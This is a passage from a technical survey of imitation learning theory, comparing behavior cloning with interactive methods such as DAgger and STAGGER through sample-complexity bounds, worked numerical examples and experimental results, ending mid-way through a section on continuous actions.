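The older guarantee combines two bounds. After n demonstrations, the clone's average error rate per step on the expert's states is at most on the order of log(|Π|/δ)/n, and a clone with error rate ε loses at most RHε. Together they limit the loss to the order of RH log(|Π|/δ)/n, which grows like H² if every step can earn a reward of 1. Foster and colleagues point out that neither bound can be improved on its own. The bound on the error rate is tight even for a class of two policies, and Ross and Bagnell's 2010 example attains the bound on the loss.

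However, different clones attain them. Suppose a car earns 1 per step over 100 steps, and consider two clones with an average error rate of 0.001:

- Clone A swerves into a ditch at the first step on days that start in fog, which is one day in ten. It can't get out, so it loses 10 on average.
- Clone B drives in the wrong gear, which earns nothing, on days with snow, which is one day in 1,000. It makes 100 mistakes on such a day and loses 0.1 on average.

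Clone A reaches the limit of RHε = 10, but the data quickly rule it out because the chance that 100 demonstrations include no foggy day is about 0.003%. Clone B has about a 90% chance of agreeing with all 100 demonstrations, but it does little damage. The older argument assumes a clone that is as hard to detect as B and as harmful as A.

Counting episodes instead of steps removes the extra factor. Let ρ be the probability that a policy disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. The policy loses at most Rρ, and it agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)^n ≤ e^(−ρn). By a union bound over the |Π| policies, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits all the data has ρ of at most log(|Π|/δ)/n. Judah and colleagues had used the same link between whole episodes and reward, and the 2021 proof for linear policies also treated each demonstration as a single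 example.

The 1,750 demonstrations that guaranteed an error rate of 1% on the keypad grid therefore also keep the loss below 1% of R for episodes of any length, again ignoring constants. The older bound requires 17,500 demonstrations for a 10-step episode and 175,000 for a 100-step episode.

### The logarithmic loss and the Hellinger distance

This counting argument works for deterministic policies that fit the data perfectly. Neural networks usually output a probability for each action, and the standard way to train them is to minimize the logarithmic loss,

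Σ_i Σ_h log( 1 / π_h(a_h^i | x_h^i) ),

where a_h^i is the expert's action at step h of demonstration i. A policy that gave the expert's action a probability of 0.5 pays 0.69 for it, and one that gave it 0.01 pays 4.6. Adding these logarithms over an episode amounts to multiplying the probabilities. The environment's own transition probabilities multiply every policy's result by the same factor, so the minimizer is the policy under which the recorded episodes, taken as wholes, were most likely.

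Foster and colleagues therefore compare policies by the probabilities they give to whole episodes. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q over episodes o is

D²(P, Q) = Σ_o ( √P(o) − √Q(o) )².

D² is 0 if the distributions are equal and 2 if they share no episode. Clone A differs from the expert only on foggy days, when the two never produce the same episode, so D² is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. For clone B it is 0.002.

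A short calculation shows why a small logarithmic loss leads to a small distance. Let P be the expert's distribution over episodes and Q that of some other policy in the class. The average of √(Q(o)/P(o)) over the expert's episodes is 1 − D²/2, which is at most e^(−D²/2). For n independent demonstrations, the product of these ratios averages at most e^(−nD²/2). The logarithmic loss prefers the other policy only if the product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality the probability of that is at most e^(−nD²/2). Allowing for every policy in the class, the policy π̂ that minimizes the loss satisfies

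D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

with probability 1 − δ. The horizon plays no role, and the expert may randomize. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the guarantee to every policy whose logarithmic loss comes close to the minimum, so the training procedure doesn't have to find the exact best fit.

For a deterministic expert, ρ is at most 4D². Together with the bound Rρ on the loss, this gives

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

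The proof avoids compounding errors because ρ is the same whether the expert or the clone acts. In an episode without any disagreement, both take the same actions and the environment responds in the same way, so the two policies produce that episode equally often. Error rates per step can depend on which policy acts. On the road with a ramp, the clone disagreed with the expert on 0.1% of steps when the expert acted and 4.9% when the clone acted, but 9.5% of episodes contained a disagreement in both cases.

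The Hellinger distance also doesn't overstate the worst-case loss by much. For any two policies, Foster and colleagues construct a reward under which the learner loses at least RD²/6, though this reward may depend on the whole history of the episode.

They also compare the logarithmic loss with the older practice of counting wrong actions. Both give the same rate if every policy in the class is deterministic and the learner fits the data perfectly. If training stops with an excess error of ε, the lost reward can grow by RHε when the learner counts wrong actions, but only by on the order of Rε under the logarithmic loss. Much of this difference comes from the units, since the count of wrong actions is averaged over steps and the logarithmic loss is summed over the episode. An excess of ε wrong actions per episode also adds only about Rε. The more practical advantage of the logarithmic loss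 is that it can train policies that randomize.

### One policy for every step

The new bound has no explicit factor of H, but log|Π| can include one. With parameter sharing, the learner uses the same policy, or the same set of adjustable numbers, at every step. On the keypad grid, the class of policies that assign one of five actions to each of nine squares has log|Π| = 9 log 5 ≈ 14.5. If the learner may choose a different rule at each of 100 steps, log|Π| is 100 times larger.

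With S states and A actions, the bound is thus on the order of RS log A/n with sharing and RHS log A/n without. When R = H, the bound without sharing becomes SH² log A/n, which is the 2020 tabular rate apart from the factor log A. Sharing also explains why the average loss on the jamming machine fell by a factor of roughly H = 20 when the correct button for each kind of part stayed the same throughout the episode.

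An expert can share parameters across steps and still behave differently at each one. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses the same parameters for every word, but its choice of each word depends on all the preceding text. For infinite policy classes, Foster and colleagues replace |Π| with the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the class, to a precision that must become finer as H grows. For a linear rule with d shared weights, the finer precision adds only logarithmic factors to a loss on the order of Rd/n.

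Interaction looks different in the two cases. Foster and colleagues analyze a version of DAgger that uses the logarithmic loss and outputs one of its n policies at random. Let Π_h be the set of rules available at step h, and μ the recoverability. For a deterministic expert, the loss is at most on the order of

μ Σ_h log(|Π_h| H/δ)/n.

Here are the two bounds for nine squares, five actions, 100 steps worth 1 each, μ = 2 and 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and the terms in δ and log H:

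| Learner | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.14 | 14.5 |
| DAgger with logarithmic loss | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Without sharing, interaction reduces the bound by a factor of R/μ = 50, consistent with the tabular separation of 2021. With sharing, cloning has the better bound unless μ is below 1. Sharing does not improve DAgger's bound because the bound sums over a separate learning problem for each step. Foster and colleagues call this dependence on H spurious and suggest that removing it may require a different algorithm. The right-hand column is also less relevant to practice, because nearly all imitation learning experiments use shared parameters.

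### Why an interactive learner can't do better in general

The table compares only upper bounds, so a better interactive algorithm might still beat cloning when parameters are shared. Foster and colleagues show that this isn't possible in general, using an environment much like clone B's. Each day is either snowy or snow-free from start to finish. The learner knows that the expert uses one of two gears in snow, but not which one. The right gear earns 1 per step on snowy days.

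Suppose snow comes on one day in n. In n days, the learner sees no snow with a probability of about 37%. It must then guess the gear, and half the time it guesses wrong and loses H on every snowy day. On average it loses about

0.37 × 0.5 × H/n ≈ 0.18 H/n.

Asking the expert doesn't help because the learner can't make it snow. Knowing the dynamics doesn't help either, since the learner already understands how the weather works. Mistakes are as recoverable as possible (μ = 1), because the learner loses nothing further if it changes gear at the next step. But the learner doesn't know that it is in the wrong gear, so it repeats the mistake at every step.

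The class in this example has only two policies, so the loss of order H/n matches the upper bound for cloning up to constants. The theorem therefore rules out any interactive method that improves on R log|Π|/n for every class. An interactive method might still do better on particular classes. Foster and colleagues list as an open problem which quantity should replace log|Π| in a bound that is exact for each class.

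Their Appendix G lets the learner run as many episodes as it likes and decide at each step whether to ask the expert. Only the episodes in which it asks at least one question count. In the proof there are m equally likely kinds of weather, and the expert uses first gear in all of them or in all but one. As in the example of narrow intervals on a line, each answer excludes a single candidate.

With m = 1,000 and H = 100 steps, a learner that has asked about 300 kinds of weather and always heard "first gear" still has a 70% chance of having missed the exception, if there is one and it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 kinds. If the learner then uses first gear throughout, it loses 0.07 on average. In general, a learner that asks in fewer than some constant fraction of m episodes on average loses on the order of H/m in at least one version of the problem. The class has m + 1 policies,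 so cloning from m demonstrations comes within a factor of about log m of this limit.

An episode counts as one query whether the expert labels one state in it or all 100. The weather doesn't change during the day, so one label per episode is enough in this environment, and m episodes use m labels, while m demonstrations contain mH labelled steps. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out saving a factor of H in labels, the unit used in later work on per-state labels. It also doesn't rule out larger savings for classes such as thresholds, where one label determines the expert's action in many states.

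### Experts who randomize

When the expert randomizes, the clone and the expert can disagree on an action even if their policies are identical, so ρ is no longer useful. Foster and colleagues use the Hellinger distance directly, together with a variance that measures how much the expert's own random choices matter:

σ² = Σ_h E[ ( Q_h(x_h, π_E) − Q_h(x_h, a_h) )² ].

The average runs over the expert's episodes, and Q is the expert's Q-function. With probability 1 − δ, behavior cloning loses at most on the order of

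√( σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n ) + R log(n) · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

If the expert is deterministic or randomizes only between equally good actions, then σ² = 0 and only the fast term remains.

If an expert flips a fair coin at each of 100 steps to choose between a button worth 1 and a button worth 0, σ² is 100 × 0.25 = 25, because each choice moves the expected reward up or down by 0.5. If a single coin flip at the start instead decides whether all 100 steps earn 1 or 0, σ² is 50² = 2,500. With log(|Π|/δ) = 10 and 10,000 demonstrations, the slow term is about 0.16 for the first expert and 1.6 for the second, ignoring constants.

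The variance σ² is at most the variance of the expert's total reward, which is at most R². When rewards are sparse and R is constant, the bound therefore doesn't grow with the horizon, except through log|Π|. For rewards of up to 1 per step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss can grow like H², even when the policy shares parameters across steps. It grows only like H if no single action, whether better or worse than the expert's, can change the expected total reward by more than a constant.

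Interaction doesn't remove this quadratic dependence. In the lower bound, the expert chooses left or right at the start of every block of K steps, with a slight bias that the learner doesn't know, and the choice determines the reward for the whole block. With one-step blocks, the learner sees a million choices over 10,000 episodes of 100 steps. Its estimate of the bias is typically off by 0.0005, which changes the reward per episode by 0.05. With a single block of 100 steps per episode, it sees only 10,000 choices, and the typical error of 0.005 changes the reward by 0.5. An interactive learner gets no more informative labels per episode than one that only watches the expert. Foster and colleagues prove that for every learner, there is some version of this problem where its loss is on the order of √(σ²/n) with probability at least 1/8. The tabular rate of 1/N for randomizing experts doesn't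 contradict this, because it is an average over datasets.

The proof of the upper bound starts from the performance difference lemma, which writes the loss as the average, over the learner's episodes, of a sum of terms Q_h(x_h, π_E) − Q_h(x_h, a_h). On the expert's episodes, this sum has mean zero and variance σ². If the Hellinger distance is small, the sum's average on the learner's episodes is also close to zero, unless the sum is occasionally very large. On the expert's episodes, the sum stays on the order of R with high probability, although it could in principle grow with H. The proof therefore stops adding terms as soon as the sum leaves that range, and bounds the probability that this happens.

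Text generation is an important example because ordinary language-model training is behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the bound has no explicit dependence on the length of the text. Foster and colleagues expect that the errors observed in practice come from the difficulty of learning the distribution well, which depends on the network, the data and the training. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, had speculated instead that compounding errors are a fundamental limit of predicting one token at a time. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) restates the horizon-free guarantee but makes a case for interaction when distilling from an expert whose feedback is noisy.

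### Where interaction may still help

Foster and colleagues describe three ways interaction can help, apart from cases where policies use a separate rule for each step or the policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy. They illustrate each with a small constructed example.

**Easier policies to learn.** A robot faces 1,000 buttons, and the expert presses one of 500 good ones at random. A good button leads to a room that gives a reward of 1. Any other button leads to a room with two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1. The expert never enters the lever room, so its demonstrations don't show which lever to pull. An interactive learner can press buttons at random, reach the lever room half the time, and ask the expert which lever to pull. Ten episodes are enough with a probability of 99.9%, and the learner never has to learn which buttons are good.

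The corresponding lower bound for offline learners is on the order of the number of buttons. It applies only to "proper" learners, which must return a policy from the class. Here, each policy in the class picks at random from some set of 500 buttons. After 100 demonstrations, a proper learner loses about 0.22 on average. An offline learner without this restriction could repeat a button from one demonstration and lose nothing. Foster and colleagues expect that a more complicated construction would extend the result to unrestricted learners, but they don't give one.

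**Knowing how good each action is.** In a variant, the expert also picks at random from a large set of good levers, and the learner sees the expert's value for every lever in the rooms it visits. An interactive learner such as AggreVaTe then needs only one visit to the lever room. Adding the same values to the demonstrations doesn't help, because the demonstrations never include that room. The lower bound again covers only proper learners. Without that restriction, an interactive learner that doesn't see values could also succeed by pulling whichever lever the expert named.

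**Deliberate exploration.** Suppose that on ordinary days the driver in the snow example can turn off to a testing ground where the expert, if asked, uses the same gear as in snow. The expert never goes there during a demonstration, and neither does DAgger, because no policy in its class takes the turn. Both cloning and DAgger therefore still lose on the order of H/n. A learner that takes the turn on purpose needs only on the order of log(1/δ) episodes, however rare the snow is. Unlike the other two examples, this one doesn't depend on the learner being proper, and the learner benefits from choosing where to ask the expert. Foster and colleagues describe the construction as somewhat contrived.

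### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues also tested how much reward a cloned policy loses relative to the expert as the episode length H changes. In each task, they recorded demonstrations from an expert neural network and trained a new network of the same design from random weights with the logarithmic loss, so the policy class contained the expert's policy. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total reward was at most 1 at every horizon. On this scale, a reward loss that stays flat as H grows corresponds to one proportional to H when every step can earn 1.

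| Task | What the policy does | Loss as the horizon grows |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Moves the joints of a simulated walking figure | Roughly unchanged from 50 to 500 steps |
| BeamRider | Plays an Atari shooting game from screen images | Unchanged or slightly lower from 50 to 500 steps |
| Car | Changes lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal | Slightly higher |
| Dyck | Closes a sequence of open brackets in the right order | Clearly higher |

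Longer episodes can help on BeamRider because n demonstrations contain nH recorded actions, and a shared policy learns from all of them. The bracket task is a small model of language generation, and its expert was a six-layer transformer. Foster and colleagues attribute the rising loss on this task to longer sequences needing a more complex policy. They report that the weights of the expert's network grew with H, much more for the brackets than for the car. This evidence is indirect, because the size of the weights is only a proxy for log|Π|.

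They also followed a single training run on Walker2d with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps. Versions of the policy with a smaller estimated Hellinger distance earned more reward. When they trained with a squared error instead of the logarithmic loss, the error on held-out data predicted reward less well, but the Hellinger distance still predicted it well.

The flat curves are consistent with the new bound, but they don't refute the old one, which is only an upper limit. Walker2d is also an easy test, since Spencer and colleagues had already found such tasks simple to clone. More importantly, none of the experiments included an interactive learner, so they don't show whether asking the expert would have helped.

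Earlier experiments often found that DAgger did better than cloning. Foster and colleagues note that these comparisons mostly used losses other than the logarithmic loss, such as the hinge loss in Ross and colleagues' 2011 experiments, and didn't separate the effect of the loss from that of interaction. Their own results give limited support to the idea that the loss helps explain DAgger's advantage. Squared error did about as well as the logarithmic loss on Walker2d and the car task. Training with squared error failed on BeamRider even with 500 demonstrations, but they suspect numerical problems or poorly chosen settings.

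## 2023–2025: Counting expert labels state by state

The 2024 lower bound counts episodes, which is a poor measure of effort for an expert who spends time on every answer. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers bounded the number of labels instead, for an expert whose answers are sometimes wrong and for a reliable expert whose answers take more effort than demonstrated actions.

### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

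Practical variants of DAgger ask for labels in only some of the states they visit. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* describes an early example, SafeDAgger, in which a separate classifier predicts whether a state is safe enough for the learner to act alone. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) developed a query rule with a bound on the number of labels. RAIL also had a bound, but assumed an expert who always gives the same answer in the same state.

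Here the expert answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. The learner must do as well as the expert's intended policy, which always takes the expert's most likely action. The margin of a state is the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the runner-up, so a small margin means that the expert is unsure. The learner has a class of functions that predict these probabilities, and at each step it does the following:

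1. Estimate the probabilities from the labels so far, and take the action with the highest estimate.
2. Find all functions in the class that stay close to the past estimates at the states it has asked about. The width w is the largest distance between any of their predictions for the current state and the current estimate.
3. Ask the expert if the estimated margin is at most 2w, and update the estimate with the answer.

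Suppose the learner estimates that the expert would say "left" with probability 0.8 and "right" with probability 0.2, a margin of 0.6. If the remaining functions give "left" a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, w is 0.14 and the learner doesn't ask. If some of them give it 0.5, w is 0.42 and the learner asks. Whenever the learner doesn't ask, all the remaining functions have the same best action. With high probability the true function is one of them, so the learner takes the intended action.

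### How many labels the rule needs

Assume that the intended policy only visits states with a margin above m, and that the learner has a class F of functions for each step. Up to constants and logarithms, the learner's total loss over all its episodes is then at most

H² log|F|/m²,

and the number of labels is at most

H² d_E log|F|/m²,

where d_E is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often the class can still surprise the learner. If the intended policy does visit states with a smaller margin, each visit adds up to H to both bounds.

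The learner can leave the intended path only at a state where it asked and its estimate was off by an amount on the order of m. Each such error adds on the order of m² to the sum of squared errors, which the regression method keeps below about log|F| for each step of the episode. Over H steps, this allows about H log|F|/m² departures, and each reduces the reward by at most H. The expert doesn't need to be confident in the states after a departure, because the factor H already covers the rest of the episode. The guarantee therefore holds for a human driver who is confident on ordinary roads but unsure in an emergency that good driving would have avoided.

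If H = 10, log|F| = 10, m = 0.5 and d_E = 5, then, ignoring constants, the total loss is at most 4,000 and the learner needs at most 20,000 labels. After 40,000 episodes, the average loss is at most 0.1, and the learner has labels for at most 5% of the 400,000 states it visited. Halving the average loss takes twice as many episodes but hardly any more labels.

The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of states such that, at each state, some function in the class differs clearly from the true one but nearly agrees with it on all earlier states. For linear functions with d weights the length is on the order of d, and for S unrelated states it is S. For a threshold on a line, the list never ends, because the points can keep approaching the threshold from the right, and each new point could still be negative. Thresholds have a star number of only 2, and binary search can learn them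 with few labels, but the eluder bound does not reflect this because it must hold even when an adversary chooses the starting states and transitions. For tasks with a single step and randomly drawn states, Sekhari and colleagues prove a bound with a smaller measure, and they leave the extension to longer episodes for future work.

They also prove a lower bound for single-step tasks with two actions. Any learner that guarantees a low total loss must request on the order of s/m² labels on some problem, where s is a version of the star number. The factor 1/m² arises because the expert's answers are noisy, so the learner has to ask several times to find out which answer an unsure expert favors.

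The constants in the paper are too large for direct use. With them, a learner that plans 100,000 episodes of ten steps could ask roughly 14,000 times about one isolated state with a margin of 0.6. Sekhari and colleagues therefore used an approximate rule with a tuned setting and a very small neural network in their experiments on balancing a pole on a cart. The learner improved more slowly per episode than DAgger but used far fewer labels. They also tried up to five experts, each of whom balanced the pole only while the cart was in a particular zone and pushed at random elsewhere. The learner did better than any single expert by following whichever one it estimated to be most confident.

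### Demonstrations by an expert who slips

Sekhari and colleagues also show that learning from demonstrations alone can require exponentially more expert effort. In their example, the margin along the intended path exceeds any threshold up to 1/4, yet every offline learner needs on the order of 2^H demonstrations to come within 1/8 of the intended policy's reward with probability 3/4.

A machine that jams on a wrong button, with three buttons, 20 steps and only one kind of part, shows how this can happen. The expert presses the right button with probability 1/2 and each wrong one with probability 1/4. On average, only one demonstration in 524,288 reaches the last step, so an offline learner rarely gets any data on that step. An interactive learner can ask the expert for a label in the first state in each of 100 episodes, choose the button the expert names most often, and repeat this at each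 later step. After 2,000 labels, it has about a 95% chance of having identified the right button at all 20 steps.

The gap arises when the expert's random errors affect the demonstrations and the learner must match the intended policy instead of what the expert actually achieves. This expert completes the task once in a million attempts, so a clone that succeeded equally rarely would have no suboptimality under the usual definition. If the expert pressed the buttons without errors, one demonstration would be enough. Sekhari and colleagues say that no such strong separation exists without noise. AggreVaTe also fails on problems like this one because it relies on the expert to finish the episode.

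The interactive learner also depends on the expert's errors being independent each time it is queried. A person with a fixed misconception would give the same wrong answer even if asked 100 times.

### STAGGER: one label per episode

Li and Zhang, in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, return to a deterministic expert whose policy belongs to a class of B candidates. Their algorithm, STAGGER ("state-wise DAgger"), asks for a single label in each episode:

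1. Give every policy in the class the same weight.
2. Run an episode. At each step, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and take its action.
3. Pick one of the visited states at random, and ask for the expert's action there.
4. Multiply the weight of each policy by the probability it gives to that action.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N labels are used up. The final policy picks one of the N weighted mixtures at random at the start of each episode.

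With probability 1 − δ, the final policy loses at most

μH (log B + 2 log(1/δ))/N.

The proof is short if all the policies are deterministic and the bound only has to hold on average. Let q be the share of the weight on policies that agree with the expert in the sampled state. The update multiplies the total weight by q. The expert's policy never loses weight, so the total cannot fall below 1/B of its initial value, and the sum of log(1/q) over all rounds is at most log B. The probability of a wrong action in the sampled state is 1 − q, which is at most log(1/q), so these probabilities also sum to at most log B. On average over the N rounds, the learner therefore errs in at most a fraction log B/N of the states it visits. An episode has H states, and each mistake lowers the expected return by at most μ.

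### What a label may cost

Let a state in a demonstration cost 1 and an interactive label cost C. Li and Zhang assume C is at least 1, because labeling a learner's episode after the fact is usually harder than performing the task. They note that short corrections by a person who takes over the controls may cost less, but they leave that case aside.

With H = R = 1,000, μ = 5, log B = 10 (about 22,000 policies) and a target loss of 10, STAGGER needs μH log B/10 = 5,000 labels, ignoring constants. The 2024 bound for behavior cloning requires R log B/10 = 1,000 demonstrations, or a million labelled states. If both kinds of label cost the same (C = 1), interaction is 200 times cheaper. At C = 50 it is four times cheaper, at C = 200 the costs are equal, and at C = 500 cloning costs less than half as much. In general, STAGGER has the better guarantee as long as C is well below R/μ. If a single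 mistake can cost the whole reward, μ equals R and STAGGER has no advantage even at C = 1.

This calculation leaves out the steps the learner takes in the environment. STAGGER runs 5,000 episodes here, up to five million steps, while cloning runs none. Li and Zhang do not count these steps against STAGGER, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a robot that can break.

### Starting from demonstrations

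Many projects begin with some recorded demonstrations and collect labels later. WARM-STAGGER discards every policy that disagrees with any demonstration and then runs STAGGER on the rest. With N_off demonstrations and N_int labels, its loss is at most on the order of the smaller of

R log(B̃/δ)/N_off and μH log(B_bc/δ)/N_int,

where B_bc is the number of policies left after the demonstrations. B̃ counts the policies that result from choosing any member of the class separately at each step.

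Up to constants, the second term is never worse than STAGGER's guarantee, but the first can be much worse than cloning's. If all steps share one rule, log B̃ can be as large as H log B. In the example above, 1,000 demonstrations would then give a bound of 10,000, which guarantees nothing because the reward is at most 1,000. The paper calls the result not significantly worse than cloning, but it compares against a cloning bound with an extra factor of H. Li and Zhang conjecture that log B can replace log B̃.

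They also construct an environment in which the combination beats either source alone. A robot walks along the edge of a cliff:

- In an edge state, the right action usually leads to another edge state and occasionally to a safe slope. Any wrong action sends the robot over the cliff for the rest of the episode.
- In a slope state, the right action leads back to the edge, and a wrong one leads to a rest area.
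- In the rest area, only one action leads back to the edge. The expert never goes there, so no demonstration shows it.

There are far more slope states than edge states, and so many actions that guessing is hopeless. For 200 edge states, 32,000 slope states and 1,000 steps, the constants in the proof give these results:

| Method | Expert effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Fewer than 200 demonstrations (200,000 actions) | At least a 50% chance of losing half the reward or more |
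| STAGGER | Up to 16,666 labels | At least a 50% chance of losing half the reward or more |
| WARM-STAGGER | 2 demonstrations (2,000 actions) and 3 labels | At least a 50% chance of matching the expert |

The clone's training data lacks most slope states, so it ends up in the rest area and stays there. STAGGER has a cold-start problem because its early policies fall off the cliff almost at once, so a randomly chosen state from the episode is nearly always the bottom of the cliff, where a label is useless. Two demonstrations cover the edge, after which the robot soon reaches the rest area and queries the expert about how to leave.

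The theorem shows that demonstrations help STAGGER, but not that they help every interactive learner. A learner that requested a label only on its first visit to each state would need about 210 labels here: one for each edge state, about ten for slope states, and one each for the bottom of the cliff and the rest area. This would cost less than the combination unless a label cost about ten times as much as a demonstrated action.

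Li and Zhang simulated a smaller version with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100 steps, averaged over 200 runs. WARM-STAGGER clearly outperformed both baselines when it started from 800 demonstrated actions, which would cover about 97% of the edge. With 200, which would cover about 60%, it still had to explore the edge first.

### Simulated bodies and a retrieval robot

Li and Zhang also compared the methods on four simulated tasks with 1,000-step episodes and 10 random seeds. They describe the tasks as MuJoCo benchmarks, although the environment names they list belong to PyBullet, a different physics simulator. With the same number of labels, STAGGER did better than cloning and varied less between runs, though its gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning using half as many labels, and on Walker it seemed worthwhile even at C = 3.

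WARM-STAGGER was tested with a total budget of 400 labels on Hopper and Ant and 1,200 on HalfCheetah and Walker, with an eighth, a quarter or a half used for demonstrations. At C = 1, it performed about as well as STAGGER, and better on Ant. At C = 2, a suitable mixture did best overall.

These budgets put cloning at a disadvantage. Li and Zhang revealed demonstrations one state at a time, so on Hopper and Ant the clone was trained on only the first 400 steps of a single episode. They justify this with Foster and colleagues' finding that such tasks depend little on the horizon. But consecutive states are similar, and 400 states spread over many episodes might have produced a better clone. Another experiment with up to 2,000 or 4,000 labels showed the same trends, but that is still only two to four demonstrations.

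Labeling every state in an episode was much less efficient than using one label per episode on Ant and HalfCheetah, because the expert had to label long stretches of early, poor behavior. The gap was smaller on Hopper and Walker, where the episode ends when the body falls.

A larger experiment supports labeling the states the learner itself visits. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tested a robot on retrieving objects from clutter in 511 scenes, with another controller as the expert.

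| Training data | Labels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's states | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Learner's states | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Expert's states | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Both, after one round of DAgger | 57,125 | 87.1% |
| Both, after three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

The second row leaves out the labels needed to train a learner well enough to visit useful states. The fourth row includes them, for a total of 57,125 labels (26,373 from demonstrations and 30,752 on the learner's states), compared with 111,555 for cloning. At these counts, interaction is cheaper than cloning if labeling one of the learner's states costs less than about 2.8 times as much as a demonstrated action.

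### What the 2024 lower bounds leave open

STAGGER does not contradict the result that no interactive method improves on cloning in general, because that result is about the number of episodes. STAGGER uses more episodes in the example above, 5,000 compared with 1,000 demonstrations for cloning. It saves labels because it needs only one per episode.

Li and Zhang also analyze TRAGGER, a version that labels whole episodes. It draws one policy at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end. Its loss after N episodes is at most 2R(log B + 2 log(1/δ))/N, which matches cloning up to a constant and doesn't depend on μ. This removes the extra dependence on H that Foster and colleagues found in their analysis of DAgger and called spurious.

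The snow example behind the 2024 lower bound also gives a lower bound on the number of labels. The learner has to wait for snow no matter how many questions it asks each day, so, as Li and Zhang observe, it needs on the order of H/ε labels to reach a loss of ε. STAGGER's upper bound in this environment, where μ = 1, is larger by only a factor of log B. For μ = 5, log B = 10 and a target loss of 10, however, the lower bound is 100 labels and the upper bound is 5,000, ignoring constants. Li and Zhang leave open the smallest number of labels needed for general environments, policy classes and values of μ.

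STAGGER could use fewer labels by choosing which states to ask about. It asks about a random state even if every policy that still has weight would take the same action there. With deterministic policies, the answer then changes nothing, so the learner can skip the question and end up with the same policy. A learner that skips these questions needs at most B − 1 labels, because each answer rules out at least one policy. For a class of 22,000 policies that limit is 21,999 labels, but the learner may need far fewer if most answers rule out many policies at once, as they do for thresholds. The lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues shows that the star number matters for single-step tasks, but neither paper gives a bound for longer episodes that combines the star number with μ.

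## 2025: Continuous actions and several players

The guarantees for behavior cloning and interactive methods count how often a learner takes exactly the expert's action, and they assume that no opponent is working against the learner. When actions are continuous, as with a steering angle, a learner can come close to the expert's action without ever matching it. In a game, an opponent can push the learner into states it has never seen. In 2025, researchers proved that demonstrations can be insufficient in both settings and looked for the least interaction needed to solve the problem in each.

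### Why a close action counts as a wrong one

Suppose the right steering angle depends on a car's position between 0 and 1, and moving the car by 0.1 changes the angle by at most 0.1. After n demonstrations, the learner knows the exact angle at n random positions. It can interpolate between them with an error of about 1/n, but at a new position its angle will almost never exactly match the expert's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that on this kind of problem the distance to the expert shrinks like 1/n, while the rate of mismatches stays at 1 for every n.

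The 2024 guarantee for behavior cloning limits the loss to R times the probability that an episode contains a disagreement. If that probability is 1, the limit is R, the largest possible loss. Rounding all angles to the nearest 0.01 makes exact matches possible again, but every action can then be off by up to 0.005, and the loss depends on how much these errors grow.

Control theory has a condition under which they don't grow, called stability. Let x_t be the state and u_t the action at step t, both lists of real numbers, and let the next state depend on them without randomness. The system is exponentially stable if any two runs of it satisfy

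‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cλ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ_{k≤t} Cλ^{t−k} ‖u_k − u′_k‖

for some C ≥ 1 and λ < 1. With C = 1 and λ = 0.9, a single action error of 0.01 shifts the next state by at most 0.01 and the state ten steps after that by at most 0.0035. Errors of 0.01 at every step never add up to more than 0.1. Simchowitz and colleagues assume stability twice: for the system on its own ("open-loop") and for the system with the expert's corrections ("closed-loop").

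If the system were also stable with the learner's corrections, the learner's loss would be at most C(2 + L)/(1 − λ) times its action errors summed over an expert episode, where L limits how fast the learner's policy changes with the state. For the values above and L = 1, this factor is 30 for any horizon. But the learner can't guarantee this stability if it doesn't know the dynamics.

### Two vehicles that look the same

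The core of the proof is a pair of systems, which one can picture as two vehicles with a position p along the road and a sideways drift d. The learner controls them with two actions, u and v:

- Vehicle 1: the next d is 1.5d + 0.75p + u, and the next p is −0.75d + v.
- Vehicle 2: the next d is −0.875d + 0.75p + u, and the next p is v.

Both vehicles come to rest without any control input. The expert stops either one in a single step, using u = −1.5d − 0.75p and v = 0.75d in vehicle 1, and u = 0.875d − 0.75p and v = 0 in vehicle 2. All demonstrations start with no drift, so they show only u = −0.75p, which is the same in both vehicles, and give no information about how to respond to drift.

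A learner that copies the expert therefore uses u = ad − 0.75p, where it has to guess the number a. At each step the drift is multiplied by 1.5 + a in vehicle 1 and by a − 0.875 in vehicle 2. These factors are 2.375 apart, so for any a at least one of them is 1.1875 or more in absolute value. In that vehicle, a drift of 0.001 grows to about 1 within 40 steps. Ignoring the drift (a = 0) doesn't help, because vehicle 1 comes to rest on its own only when drift and position counteract each other, and copying the expert's response to p stops them from doing so.

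A learner can copy linear rules like these exactly, so the full construction also needs something to cause the first small drift. Half of the episodes start in a separate region, where the expert's first action is a complicated smooth function of the state. The learner gets this action slightly wrong and drifts, while the expert never does.

### An error that grows exponentially

The main theorem covers every learner that works from demonstrations alone and returns a "simple" policy. A simple policy depends only on the current state and changes smoothly with it, and any randomness it adds is the same in all states. Let ε_n be the action error that the best learner can reach on the expert's own states after n demonstrations. For every such learner there is a problem, stable in both senses, on which its loss is at least on the order of

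min{ 1.05^H ε_n, 1/(ML²) },

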